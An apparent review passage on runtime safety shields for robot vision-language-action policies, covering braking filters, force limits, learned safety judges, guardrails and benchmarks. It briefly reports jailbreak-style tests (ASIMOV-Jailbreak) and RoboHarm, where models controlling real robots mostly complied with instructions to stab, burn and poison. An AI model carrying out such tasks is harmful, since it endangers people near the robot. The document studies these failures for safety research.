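3. A planner computes the fastest smooth motion through all the waypoints within each joint's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This takes about 5 milliseconds.
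4. A thousand times per second, PACS reads the latest measurement of the person's position and checks the next piece of the motion together with a stop. One check takes 0.20 milliseconds on average.
5. The robot executes the piece or brakes. After braking, it can resume along the same path once a recovery motion passes the check.

A chunk of six 33-millisecond actions lasts about 0.2 seconds, so a shield that checks every millisecond can run roughly 200 checks before the next chunk. It can therefore react to a hand that was not in the policy's last image. Its reaction time also depends on the sensors, because checking every millisecond helps little if the position measurement is 100 milliseconds old. PACS includes this delay in the reachable set, which makes the set larger and the robot more cautious.

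Leaving joint speeds out of the policy's inputs keeps braking from disrupting its behavior. The policy receives only camera images and joint angles, so an arm that has slowed down gives the same joint readings as one passing the same point at full speed. If the policy also received speeds, a slow arm could produce inputs unlike those in its training data.

### Keeping apart or touching gently

PACS can enforce either of two rules from industrial robotics. Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to be at a complete stop before contact becomes possible. Power and force limiting permits contact if the robot moves gently enough not to cause pain or injury. In PACS, both take the form

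$$\text{no contact is possible} \quad \text{or} \quad T_{\text{robot}}(t) \leq T_{\text{safe}}(t)$$

where $T_{\text{robot}}$ is the robot's kinetic energy and $T_{\text{safe}}$ is the permitted limit. Separation monitoring sets the limit to zero. For power and force limiting, Römer and colleagues use 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move away, 0.014 joules for a hand the robot could clamp against something, and 0.001 joules for an eye. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 3 kilograms (an assumed value), these limits correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 2.6 centimetres per second.

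Separation monitoring needs a minimum distance between robot and person. Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, compute it as

$$S = (v_r + v_h)\,t_{\text{react}} + \left(\frac{v_r}{2} + v_h\right) t_{\text{stop}} + C$$

where $v_r$ and $v_h$ are the speeds at which robot and person approach each other. $C$ here combines several margins, for the person's reach and for errors in both measured positions. The robot's speed counts only half during braking because that is its average speed if it slows evenly. Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and a margin of 0.1 metres:

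$$S = 2.1 \times 0.1 + 1.85 \times 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.865 \text{ metres}$$

So the robot has to begin its stop when the person is about 87 centimetres away. The person covers 64 of those centimetres and the robot only 12.5. Halving the robot's speed would shorten the distance by just 6 centimetres if it still took 0.3 seconds to stop. If it also stopped in half the time, the distance would fall to 54 centimetres. At the original speed and stopping time, slower sensing that raised the reaction time to 0.4 seconds would increase the distance to 1.5 metres.

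The reaction time was that long in Podgorelec and colleagues' own tests, in which a laser scanner monitored an industrial arm moving at 0.2 metres per second. The robot stopped without a collision every time, but in 3 of 12 measured trials it stopped closer to the person than the required 20 centimetres. In two of these trials the person reached towards the robot, and the scanner detected their hands late or not at all. At a fast walking pace, only 6 of 10 trials met the requirement. The formula gives the right distance only if the sensor detects the person in time, and a hand is harder to detect than a torso.

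The formula treats the problem as a single distance, whereas reachable sets account for shape and direction. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes an intermediate approach that computes the volume the arm could sweep through while stopping and adds a separate space for the person.

A robot can also combine the two rules by slowing to a harmless speed when someone comes near. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) used neural networks to locate people, and in some versions individual body parts, and set the robot's speed accordingly. This shortened a screwing task by up to 15 percent compared with conventional safety equipment. They present the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

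The International Organization for Standardization named these rules for robots working near people in its technical specification TS 15066 (ISO, 2016). Most of the specification's requirements are now in ISO 10218-2, a full standard for industrial robot applications, which ISO (2025) revised in February. Each rule has its own clause in the standard, and the annex on separation distance is binding, while the one on contact limits is guidance. The standard also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task program, can count as collaborative. This definition is awkward for a VLA, which has no fixed task program to verify.

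ISO still lists TS 15066 as current but has marked it as due for revision since June 2025, although it has also abandoned a project to revise it. Neither TS 15066 nor ISO 10218-2 covers home robots. ISO 10218-2 excludes household products, healthcare and service robots open to the public, and TS 15066 applies only to industrial robots, though its text suggests that its principles may be useful elsewhere.

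### What braking costs

Römer and colleagues first tested PACS in simulation on three tasks: lifting a block, moving a can, and fitting a square nut over a peg. A ball moved around the table as an obstacle. They trained a diffusion policy on 200 demonstrations per task and ran 100 trials per setting. The figures are task success rates:

| | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, direct control of the gripper | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
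| PACS with braking switched off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| PACS, separation monitoring | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, power and force limiting | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Barrier filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Success is about 20 percentage points lower in the PACS rows than in the first row, but braking does not cause the drop. In the second row, PACS plans the same joint motions but never executes a stop, and success is already down to 0.70. Turning braking on changes the average by no more than two points in either direction.

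The loss therefore comes from converting the policy's output into a joint trajectory. The policy commands the gripper but PACS moves the joints, and Römer and colleagues think small errors in translating gripper commands into joint motions are the most likely cause, particularly on the nut task, which needs precision. A policy that outputs joint angles would not need this translation. Some of the gap may also come from a difference in settings, since the direct controller executed eight 50-millisecond actions per chunk and PACS executed two 100-millisecond actions.

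The barrier filter also used this translation, so its 0.04 should be compared with 0.70 rather than 0.91, which is still a very large drop. Planning through several actions at once also matters. When PACS planned for one action at a time, average success was 0.41 with separation monitoring and 0.44 with power and force limiting.

The physical tests used a Franka arm and policies that output joint angles, each trained on 50 demonstrations per task. In the sorting task, the robot put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones from the same table, and no contact was allowed. In the handover task it took blocks from a person's moving hand. In the feeding task it put a forkful of food into a mouth, which for the measured trials was a hole in a printed face. Each row covers 30 trials per setting:

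| Task and policy | Success without PACS | Success with PACS | Time in violation without PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 0.77 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 1.00 | 0.97 | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 85% |

Every trial without PACS contained a violation, so the safe success rate was zero. There were no violations with PACS, so every successful trial was also safe. But the paper counts a violation whenever the robot could, in the worst case, have made contact with too much energy, even if it hit no one. The results are also stronger evidence about diffusion policies than about VLAs. SmolVLA struggled with sorting and feeding, so Römer and colleagues evaluated it only on the handover.

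On the sorting task, a barrier filter completed 13 of 30 trials, compared with 24 for PACS. It often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy had difficulty recovering. This looks like the opposite of the result for AEGIS, a barrier filter that raised the task success of π0.5. But the obstacles in the AEGIS tests did not move by themselves, and π0.5 has had far more training than a policy with 50 demonstrations. The effect of a detour on task success probably depends on both how the obstacles move and how much training the policy has had.

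### An obstacle that stays in the way

If a milk carton is between the gripper and the basket, a barrier filter might move the gripper around it. PACS stops the arm for as long as the policy outputs the same path, so the robot may never finish the task.

This is the main objection to braking, and Römer and colleagues largely accept it. They designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work on replanning the path. People usually move out of the way, so waiting is often enough. A stationary obstacle, such as a carton, gives a slower planner time to find a way around it. The induction holds for any path, so PACS could check the planner's detour just as it checks the policy's own motions.

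This reply keeps the safety proof but gives up part of the original argument, because once a planner chooses the route, the arm leaves the policy's path and may again reach states unfamiliar to the policy. Römer and colleagues report that RAIL, an earlier filter that used reachable sets to avoid stationary obstacles, noticeably reduced task performance. A robot that has to get past the carton needs a policy that can continue from the other side, for instance because its training included such detours.

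### When contact is the task

A robot cannot push a plug into a socket if its shield keeps it away from objects or stops it at every contact, so the shield must instead limit how the arm pushes. *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) does this by changing what the VLA controls. Its network, built on OpenVLA, identifies the object and the slot, estimates the stage of the task, and proposes how stiff or yielding the arm should be, rather than sending movements to the motors. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a vision-language model to adapt the arm's response to contact, for VLAs that output positions without accounting for force.

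In PaCo-VLA the arm behaves like a weight attached to a spring and a damper:

$$M\dot v + D v + K x = F$$

Here $F$ is the measured contact force, $x$ is the arm's displacement from its reference position, and $v$ is its velocity relative to that reference. The network proposes the virtual mass $M$, the damping $D$ and the stiffness $K$ for each of six axes. A low $K$ lets the plug shift sideways when it catches on the rim of the socket.

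Changing these numbers during contact can add energy. A spring displaced by 1 centimetre with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre stores 0.025 joules. If the network suddenly raises the stiffness to 2,000, the same spring stores 0.1 joules, and the arm can release the extra 0.075 joules into the socket. A passive system never gives out more energy than it has stored or received, and the shield must keep the arm passive whatever the network outputs.

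The shield runs 250 times per second and has three stages. It first clips each number to a fixed range, such as 0 to 2,000 for stiffness. It then makes sure there is enough damping to support any increase in mass:

$$2D - \frac{M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}}{\Delta t} \geq 2d_{\text{margin}}$$

With a step of 0.004 seconds and a margin $d_{\text{margin}}$ of 2, raising the mass from 1 to 2 kilograms in one step requires a damping of at least 127. The shield raises the damping if it can and otherwise allows a smaller increase in mass.

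The third stage is an energy tank, which is a running account rather than a physical part. Energy that the damping dissipates goes into the account, up to a maximum. Any increase in mass or stiffness costs

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i [\Delta M_i]_+\,\bar v_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i [\Delta K_i]_+\,\bar x_i^2$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ counts increases only, and $\bar v_i$ and $\bar x_i$ are upper bounds on velocity and displacement. The shield charges 1.2 times this amount, for safety. If the account cannot cover it without falling below a minimum of 0.5, the shield applies only the fraction of the change that it can afford. In the spring example, with an upper bound of 1 centimetre, the charge is 0.09 joules. An account holding 0.545 joules can pay half of that, so the stiffness rises to 1,250 instead of 2,000.

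The proof adds the energy in the virtual mass and spring to the energy stored in the tank. Increasing the mass or stiffness adds no more energy than the tank releases, and the tank receives no more than the damping has dissipated. Apart from a small numerical error, the total can therefore grow only when the surroundings do work on the arm. This holds for any proposal, as long as the velocity and displacement stay within their bounds.

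However, passivity limits energy but not force, so a stiff arm can press very hard while exchanging little energy. The tank also starts at 10, which in joules is more than 35 times the energy that PACS allows in a collision with a free hand. PaCo-VLA therefore has a separate force monitor, which cuts the speed to 40 percent when the sideways force reaches 15 newtons and stops the arm at 25 newtons.

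The simulated results show that the monitor is necessary but does not catch everything. With the shield, none of 1,000 deliberately bad proposals broke the damping condition, compared with 50.5 percent without it. In 192 simulated plug insertions, PaCo-VLA again had no passivity violations and completed 31.8 percent of trials, more than any of the five conventional controllers. But it stayed within all its limits in only 95.3 percent of trials, the lowest rate of the six, so the remaining trials must have exceeded the limits on force or torque. When Cao and colleagues fed random proposals through the same shield in another experiment, that rate fell to 79.2 percent. A poor proposal can still lead to excessive force, even though the energy proof holds.

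On a physical arm, none of 90 plug-insertion trials exceeded the force limits. PaCo-VLA completed 27 of 30 trials, compared with 18 for a controller with an energy tank but no VLA, and 11 for a version of the shielded controller without the VLA's information about the task. All three used the same force thresholds, so the difference in success comes mainly from better proposals. In a harder task, plugging in an electric car charger, PaCo-VLA succeeded in 17 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 4.

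## Learned models that judge what an action will do

Barrier filters and braking shields need a hazard that an engineer can express as a distance, a speed or a force. Many household hazards can't be expressed this way. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end spills them, even if it hits nothing and moves at a harmless speed. Whether turning on a microwave is safe depends on whether it contains soup or a fork. Supporters of learned judges argue that a shield for such cases must predict an action's consequences, or at least recognise what makes the action dangerous in the current scene.

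Adding a warning to the VLA's instruction is not a reliable substitute for a separate judge. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* reports that naming a constraint in the prompt can have little effect on a VLA's actions, since a policy may not follow kinds of warnings that were absent from its training data. A separate judge works even if the policy never learned to follow such warnings.

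### Predicting a spill before it is visible

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for a robot arm that handles an open bag of Skittles. A camera shows a spill only once the sweets have fallen, when it is too late to intervene. The spill may have become unavoidable earlier, because no action can keep the sweets inside after a hard pull on the bag. The filter therefore has to recognise states from which a spill is unavoidable.

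It does this with three learned parts. The first is a world model, a network that predicts what happens next. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and predicts the next latent state $z'$ for any action $a$. The second is a classifier that outputs a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the sweets have spilled. People labelled the images on which it learned. The third part estimates the value

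$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\Big\}$$

The value is the lowest margin that the robot will reach from now on if it acts as safely as it can. Suppose the margin is 0.8 now. If the arm keeps pulling, the margin will drop to −0.2, but if the arm lowers the bag, the margin will never drop below 0.3. The value is 0.3 because the robot can still lower the bag. One more pull may leave the robot with no way to avoid a margin of −0.2. The value would then be −0.2, although no sweet has fallen yet.

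Nakamura and colleagues trained the value by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so the training required no further real spills. The same training produces a safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest value. Fifteen times per second, the filter predicts the latent state after the proposed action and computes that state's value. If the value is above 0.3, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. A threshold of zero would be enough in theory, but the extra margin allows for errors in the networks.

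The world model learned from 1,300 recorded trajectories. In 1,000 the arm moved at random, in 150 a person lifted the bag without spilling, and in the other 150 a person spilled sweets on the table. To get a bad policy, Nakamura and colleagues sealed the bag's opening on the inside and recorded demonstrations in which the arm lifted it by the closed end. A policy trained on these demonstrations often spilled about 85 percent of the sweets when the bag was unsealed. The filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 percent, which fits a drop from 11 runs in 15 to 4. All but one of the remaining spills involved less than 5 percent of the sweets. A good policy lost one sweet across 15 runs both with and without the filter.

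In a simulated task, the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, a constraint that can't be expressed as a distance. In one recorded failure, the value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter raised safe success from 64 to 80 percent, but a red block still fell in the other 20 percent.

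A latent filter has no guarantee comparable to forward invariance. Even with perfect training, its assurance would hold only relative to the data that the world model and the classifier learned from. Nakamura and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated car. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. That error is cautious, but a world model could also predict that an unfamiliar action is harmless when it isn't, and the filter would then pass it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses this weakness, which affects both the filter's training and its run-time checks because both rely on predicted futures.

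### One filter for many written constraints

A filter trained to prevent spilled sweets doesn't keep a robot away from a wine bottle. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tests whether one filter can enforce whatever constraint a sentence describes, such as "avoid the wine bottle". The vision-language backbone of π0.5 processes the sentence and the camera images, and a learned critic estimates the smallest safety margin the robot would have under that constraint at any point after taking the proposed action. If that margin is too small, the filter samples at least 100 other actions, mostly small variations of the proposed one, and executes the passing action closest to the original. If none passes, it falls back on a learned safety policy.

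The study compares this general filter with a set of separate filters, each trained for one constraint. In the grabbing task, the robot moves a block to a goal region and must avoid one or two of three objects on the table. In the wiping task, it cleans the table under the same constraint. In the stacking tasks, the constraint names the block that the robot must grasp next. The robot follows a simple script that ignores the constraint, not a VLA. All figures are percentages over the same 50 scenes, with filters that work from camera images:

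| Task | Filter | Success | Violation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing | None | 100 | 76 | – |
| | Separate | 54 | 56 | 18.6 |
| | General | 40 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Wiping | None | 62 | 84 | – |
| | Separate | 6.4 | 58 | 17.9 |
| | General | 6.4 | 72 | 12.5 |
| Stacking 3 blocks | None | 0 | 100 | – |
| | Separate | 34 | 26 | 39.6 |
| | General | 52 | 20 | 31.6 |
| Stacking 4 blocks | None | 0 | 100 | – |
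| | Separate | 2 | 50 | 72.4 |
| | General | 0 | 36 | 68.8 |

Success in the wiping task is the average share of dirt removed, and intervention is the average share of time steps with an intervention. A violation is a collision with a forbidden object or, in the stacking tasks, an episode in which the robot grasped a wrong block or no block.

The general filter compares well with the separate ones. It is better at stacking order and worse at wiping, and the difference in grabbing collisions is five scenes out of 50, which could be chance. But neither version is good enough to rely on. Without a filter, the robot completes every grabbing episode but collides in 76 percent of them, so its safe success rate is 24 percent. With the general filter, it completes 40 percent of episodes and avoids collisions in 54 percent. Depending on how many of the completed episodes were also collision-free,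 the safe success rate could be from 0 to 40 percent, so the filter may not have improved it.

Even when the general filter received exact object positions from the simulator, the robot collided in 46 percent of grabbing episodes and 48 percent of wiping episodes, so better vision alone would not have prevented these collisions. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other.

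The filter responds to the wording. When the script drove the arm towards an object in the grabbing task, the arm touched the object in 74 percent of runs if the sentence did not mention it and in 26 percent if the sentence forbade it. With objects that had not appeared in training, the figures were 60 and 52 percent, so the wording made little difference.

The constraint is given as a sentence, but the hazard in this study is still geometric because the simulator supplied the distance to the named object as the margin during training. To train the filter on spills or unstable stacks, a person or a model would have to label the failures. The study tested eleven vision-language models as labellers on 250 images with a failure and 250 without. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4 percent of the failures. Five models recognised fewer than 10 percent and classified nearly everything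 as safe.

### Rules that a language model writes for the scene

Vision-language models can also contribute general knowledge, such as that metal does not belong in a microwave. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that turns such knowledge into short programs. The guardrail supervises planning agents that issue commands like "turn on the microwave", so in a robot with a VLA it would sit above the VLA and check the planner's instructions.

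Before each command, RoboSafe uses a vision-language model to list the visible objects and their relevant properties, such as whether they are sharp. It retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory of earlier hazards, and the model uses them to write rules for the current scene. One rule might check whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. A Python interpreter runs the rules, and if any rule detects a hazard, RoboSafe blocks the command.

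Other rules cover the order of commands. The robot may have to take a fork out of the microwave before turning it on, turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on, or follow one action immediately with another. If the plan breaks such a rule, RoboSafe inserts the missing step, then resumes the original plan.

In a household simulator, three planning agents carried out 84 percent of hazardous instructions without a guardrail and 5 percent with RoboSafe. Their completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 96 to 89 percent. With ThinkSafe, a competing guardrail that asks a model about each action, they carried out 8 percent of hazardous instructions but completed only 24 percent of harmless tasks. On long tasks with rules about the order of steps, the agents produced a safe plan in 10 percent of cases without RoboSafe and still only 37 percent with it.

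*RoboSafe* reports a run time of 0.15 seconds per action, compared with 0.13 without a guardrail. The extra 0.02 seconds seems too short for a call to a large vision-language model, so the figure may cover running the rules but not writing them. The evidence from a physical robot is two demonstrations on a small arm. In one, RoboSafe stopped the arm after it had picked up a knife but before it could swing it.

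Because the rules are explicit, an engineer can read them and see why RoboSafe blocked a command. But a rule about holding a knife does not help steer the blade past someone's hand. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) links rules to motion in a two-armed robot. A language model identifies unsafe spatial relations, such as a liquid above electronics, and a control barrier function constrains the arms' motion to prevent them. For a cup and a laptop, $h$ could be the horizontal distance between the cup and the laptop's edge. The barrier filter then treats the space above the laptop like a solid obstacle. The paper describes the result as guaranteed safe operation well beyond collision avoidance. The guarantee can cover only the relations that the language model has listed and the objects that the robot has located correctly, so if the model omits the laptop,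 the filter lets the cup pass over it.

### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

Google DeepMind tests this kind of judgement with ASIMOV, a family of benchmarks that it has extended several times. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the first version, which contained questions about images and written scenarios. The score was the share of answers that agreed with human judgements of safety. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) added video and questions about the limits of a particular robot body. Models did worse on images and video than on text and had trouble staying within the robot's limits, and those small enough to answer quickly were usually less accurate.

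The newer parts test decisions by a model that supervises the robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, ASIMOV-Agentic tests four abilities:

- refusing tasks that violate operating limits
- triggering interventions such as a protective stop, for example after a hardware fault or when a person is too close
- keeping the VLA from attempting tasks that are infeasible or unlike its training data
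- asking a human for help when the instruction or the scene is unclear

ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November 2026, contains hundreds of instructions that disguise an unsafe request. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises Google's newest robots, resisted 99.5 percent of them, compared with 82 percent for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. These are Google's own figures, and nobody outside the company has verified them.

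Other models refuse much less readily, at least on another test. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which the organisation Robocurve gave three models control of real two-armed robots and asked them to do five hazardous tasks. Robocurve recorded 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task.

A high ASIMOV score is not enough to certify a robot as safe. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, objects that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model's behaviour under test conditions and leaves open what a specific robot may do at a specific site. Google DeepMind's models can stop when a person comes near, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". ASIMOV's questions and supervisory decisions also do not show whether a model can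 tell which of two similar arm movements will knock over a glass. A shield that corrects a VLA's motion needs this ability.

### Sixteen candidates and a perfect simulator

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tests that ability directly. Policies such as π0.5 start from random noise, so running the network 16 times on the same image gives 16 different action chunks. A shield could predict the outcome of each and execute a safe one. To measure the most this could achieve, Bolla used the simulator itself as the world model, which made every prediction exact.

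Each chunk contains ten actions, or half a second of motion, and the robot executes five before the next decision. The filter first simulates the nominal chunk, and the robot executes it if it is safe. Otherwise, the filter simulates the other 15 and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, the filter also tries lifting the gripper by about 2 centimetres, either straight up or slightly away from the nearest object. An episode counts as unsafe if an object that the robot should leave alone moves by more than 5 millimetres, if a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, if the arm hits itself, or if a carried object tilts too far.

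Bolla compared each filtered episode with an unfiltered one that had the same task, layout and random noise. LIBERO-10 has longer tasks than LIBERO-Spatial, and LIBERO-Plus varies the conditions of both.

| Policy | Benchmark | Pairs | Gain in safe episodes, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Spatial | 400 | 11.5 (7.8 to 15.8) |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | 200 | 23.5 (17.5 to 29.5) |
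| π0-FAST | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 12.6 (9.6 to 15.6) |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-10 | 500 | 23.0 (19.0 to 27.2) |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | 14.8 (11.8 to 17.8) |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus-Spatial | 210 | 15.7 (11.0 to 20.5) |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus-10 | 210 | 25.7 (20.0 to 31.9) |

With π0.5, the filter departed from the nominal chunk at only 3.6 percent of decisions on LIBERO-Spatial and 4.9 percent on LIBERO-10. On LIBERO-10, the share of completed tasks fell from 88 to 83 percent, but safe success rose from 62.0 to 81.5 percent. On three tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, safe success rose by 30.8 points. Most of that gain came from one task, which Bolla had chosen after an exploratory run.

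### Recognising danger and choosing an action

A real robot has no perfect simulator, so Bolla trained six networks, called critics, to estimate the probability that a chunk would cause a violation. The usual score for such a critic is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen unsafe example a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect critic scores 1.

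A critic can get a high AUROC without being able to tell safe candidate actions from unsafe ones at the same decision. Suppose the robot chooses among 16 candidates at each of two decisions. At the first, the gripper is right beside a glass and 14 candidates are unsafe. At the second, it is over an empty part of the table and only 2 are unsafe. Suppose also that the critic ignores the candidates and gives a danger score of 0.9 to everything near the glass and 0.1 to everything else. The 16 unsafe and 16 safe candidates form 256 unsafe–safe pairs, of which the critic orders 196 correctly, orders 4 wrongly and ties 56. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is $(196 + 28)/256 = 0.875$. But all 16 candidates beside the glass have the same score, so the critic can't help the robot find the two safe ones where it most needs to.

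Bolla's critics performed much like this one. The five that received the candidate chunk as input had AUROCs between 0.778 and 0.864 across all decisions. The sixth received only the current state and also scored 0.864. To measure how well the critics could tell safe candidates from unsafe ones at the same decision, Bolla computed a separate AUROC for each decision that had both and averaged the results. The five critics' averages were between 0.551 and 0.560, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the nominal chunk was unsafe and a safe candidate existed, the best critic picked a safe one 56 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a random pick.

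Models that predict the future explicitly did no better. A world model of the same general type as the one in the Skittles experiment ranked candidates at chance level. Cosmos Policy, which generates video of the expected outcome, predicted the positions of disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 millimetres, worse than the 5.8 millimetres from assuming that nothing would move.

These results seem to conflict with those of Nakamura and colleagues, whose safety policy also has to choose actions and did prevent spills. The training data may explain the difference. The Skittles model learned a single task from recordings full of random actions, which included very different actions in similar states. Bolla's critics had to distinguish between candidates from a single policy, and only 1,641 of their 46,202 training decisions had both safe and unsafe candidates to compare.

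### Errors of a few millimetres

The exact simulator also has exact object positions, which no camera can provide. Bolla added random errors to the positions of all objects the robot was not touching. A median error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70 percent of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34 percent on LIBERO-10. Part of this loss comes from the definition of a violation. If an error already makes an object appear to have moved more than 5 millimetres, the filter cannot detect a new violation. Without this effect, the losses were 39 and 21 percent.

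Barrier filters tolerate much larger errors. Agarwal's kept most of its benefit when its ellipsoid was 2.5 centimetres out of place. The two studies measure different things, but the gap is plausible. A barrier filter only has to keep the gripper away from an object, whereas Bolla's filter has to predict whether the gripper will brush against the object and how far the object will slide.

Position errors also impair the choice of a safe replacement sooner than the detection of unsafe actions. On recorded LIBERO-Spatial decisions with a median position error of 2.35 millimetres, the simulator still detected unsafe nominal chunks with an AUROC of 0.95, but the share of safe replacements it picked fell from 100 to 61 percent, with 28 percent expected by chance. Occasional large errors are especially harmful. A network that estimated positions from images had a median error of 0.56 millimetres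 for objects other than the target, but one estimate in ten was off by 3.4 millimetres or more. Its errors removed more of the safety gain than random errors with a similar median.

The method is also far too slow for the robot, which executes its five actions in 0.25 seconds. On Bolla's machine, checking a safe nominal chunk took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on average, and dealing with an unsafe one took 5 to 8 seconds.

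### How much choosing matters

Bolla's follow-up tests weaken the case for ranking candidates at all. In one version, the filter skipped the other 15 chunks and tried only the two lifting motions when the nominal chunk was unsafe. Its safety rate came within 0.8 points of the full filter's on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.5 points on LIBERO-10, though its task success was slightly lower. Ranking without the lifting motions fell short of the full filter's safety rate by 5.8 and 9.5 points. The policy's candidates often share the same mistake. In more than 40 percent of decisions where the nominal chunk was unsafe, even 64 candidates did not include a safe one.

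For π0.5, then, most of the benefit came from detecting an unsafe chunk and replacing it with a simple motion. The filter still has to compare actions in one state, because it must predict whether the lift is safer than the chunk. But it compares at most three options, and a lift differs from the nominal chunk more clearly than another sample from the same policy does.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* is a workshop paper by a single independent researcher, and all of its results come from simulation. The gains with the exact simulator are the best supported, since they appear with three policies and rest on hundreds of paired episodes. They show how much this filter could gain from perfect predictions, so gains on a real robot should be smaller. The negative result about learned critics covers only critics trained on one policy with few informative examples, and better data might improve them.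 In a later check, ranking improved slightly as the number of informative training decisions grew, but the critics did not pick safe candidates detectably more often. The paper's distinction between detecting and choosing does not depend on these numbers, and it applies to any study that reports only an AUROC pooled over many states.

### When a learned judge could be trusted to choose

A learned judge should at least beat a critic that never sees the action. Researchers can test this easily in a simulator by restoring the same state before running each candidate action, then checking whether the judge ranks the safe actions higher. The test needs many states with both safe and unsafe candidates, including some with policies, objects and hazards absent from training. Otherwise it could miss that a judge trained on bottles fails on an unfamiliar object such as a teapot.

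A judge that ranks candidates well would still have to improve the robot's behaviour. The natural baseline is a filter that detects an unsafe chunk and always responds with the same simple motion, since that was nearly as safe in Bolla's tests. If the judge does not achieve a higher safe success rate than this filter, the extra computation gains nothing. The judge also has to finish before the robot needs its next action, and it has to work with positions estimated from cameras, which occasionally contain large errors.

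Researchers would need to run far more physical trials than they have so far. If a robot completes 15 runs without a spill, its true spill rate could still be as high as 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a spill, and the limit applies only to the kinds of scene tested.

A weaker judge can still be useful if another shield checks its choice. For example, a learned judge could select the action chunk, and the braking filter PACS could stop the arm before it hits a person. This does not protect the bag of sweets, because PACS has no information about spills.

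## Building the constraint into the policy itself

Barrier filters, braking shields and learned judges all correct actions that the policy has already generated. Supporters of the fourth approach want a policy that needs fewer corrections, since each one can disrupt the task. They also argue that a correction disturbs the policy less if it is made while the network is still generating the action, because the network can then adjust the rest of the motion to it.

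Constrained learning builds the constraint into the policy by retraining the network. Barrier-enhanced flow matching instead corrects each action chunk during generation, without changing the network.

### Putting a price on violations

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained learning to a simulated mobile robot that searches homes for objects and picks them up. They wrote programs that detect five kinds of unsafe behaviour: colliding in tight corners, hitting something that has just left the camera's view, disturbing fragile items near the target, making a precariously placed object fall, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each violation adds 1 to the episode's cost. Training then solves

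$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \leq b$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ over an episode, $J_c$ is its expected cost and $b$ is the limit. The usual method subtracts the cost from the reward at a price $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts the price during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - b)\big)$$

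If a violation earns the policy one unit of reward, a penalty of 0.5 per violation still leaves it with a net gain, while a penalty of 2 leaves it with a net loss. The penalty rises while violations are above the limit and falls when they are below it, so nobody has to guess the right value in advance.

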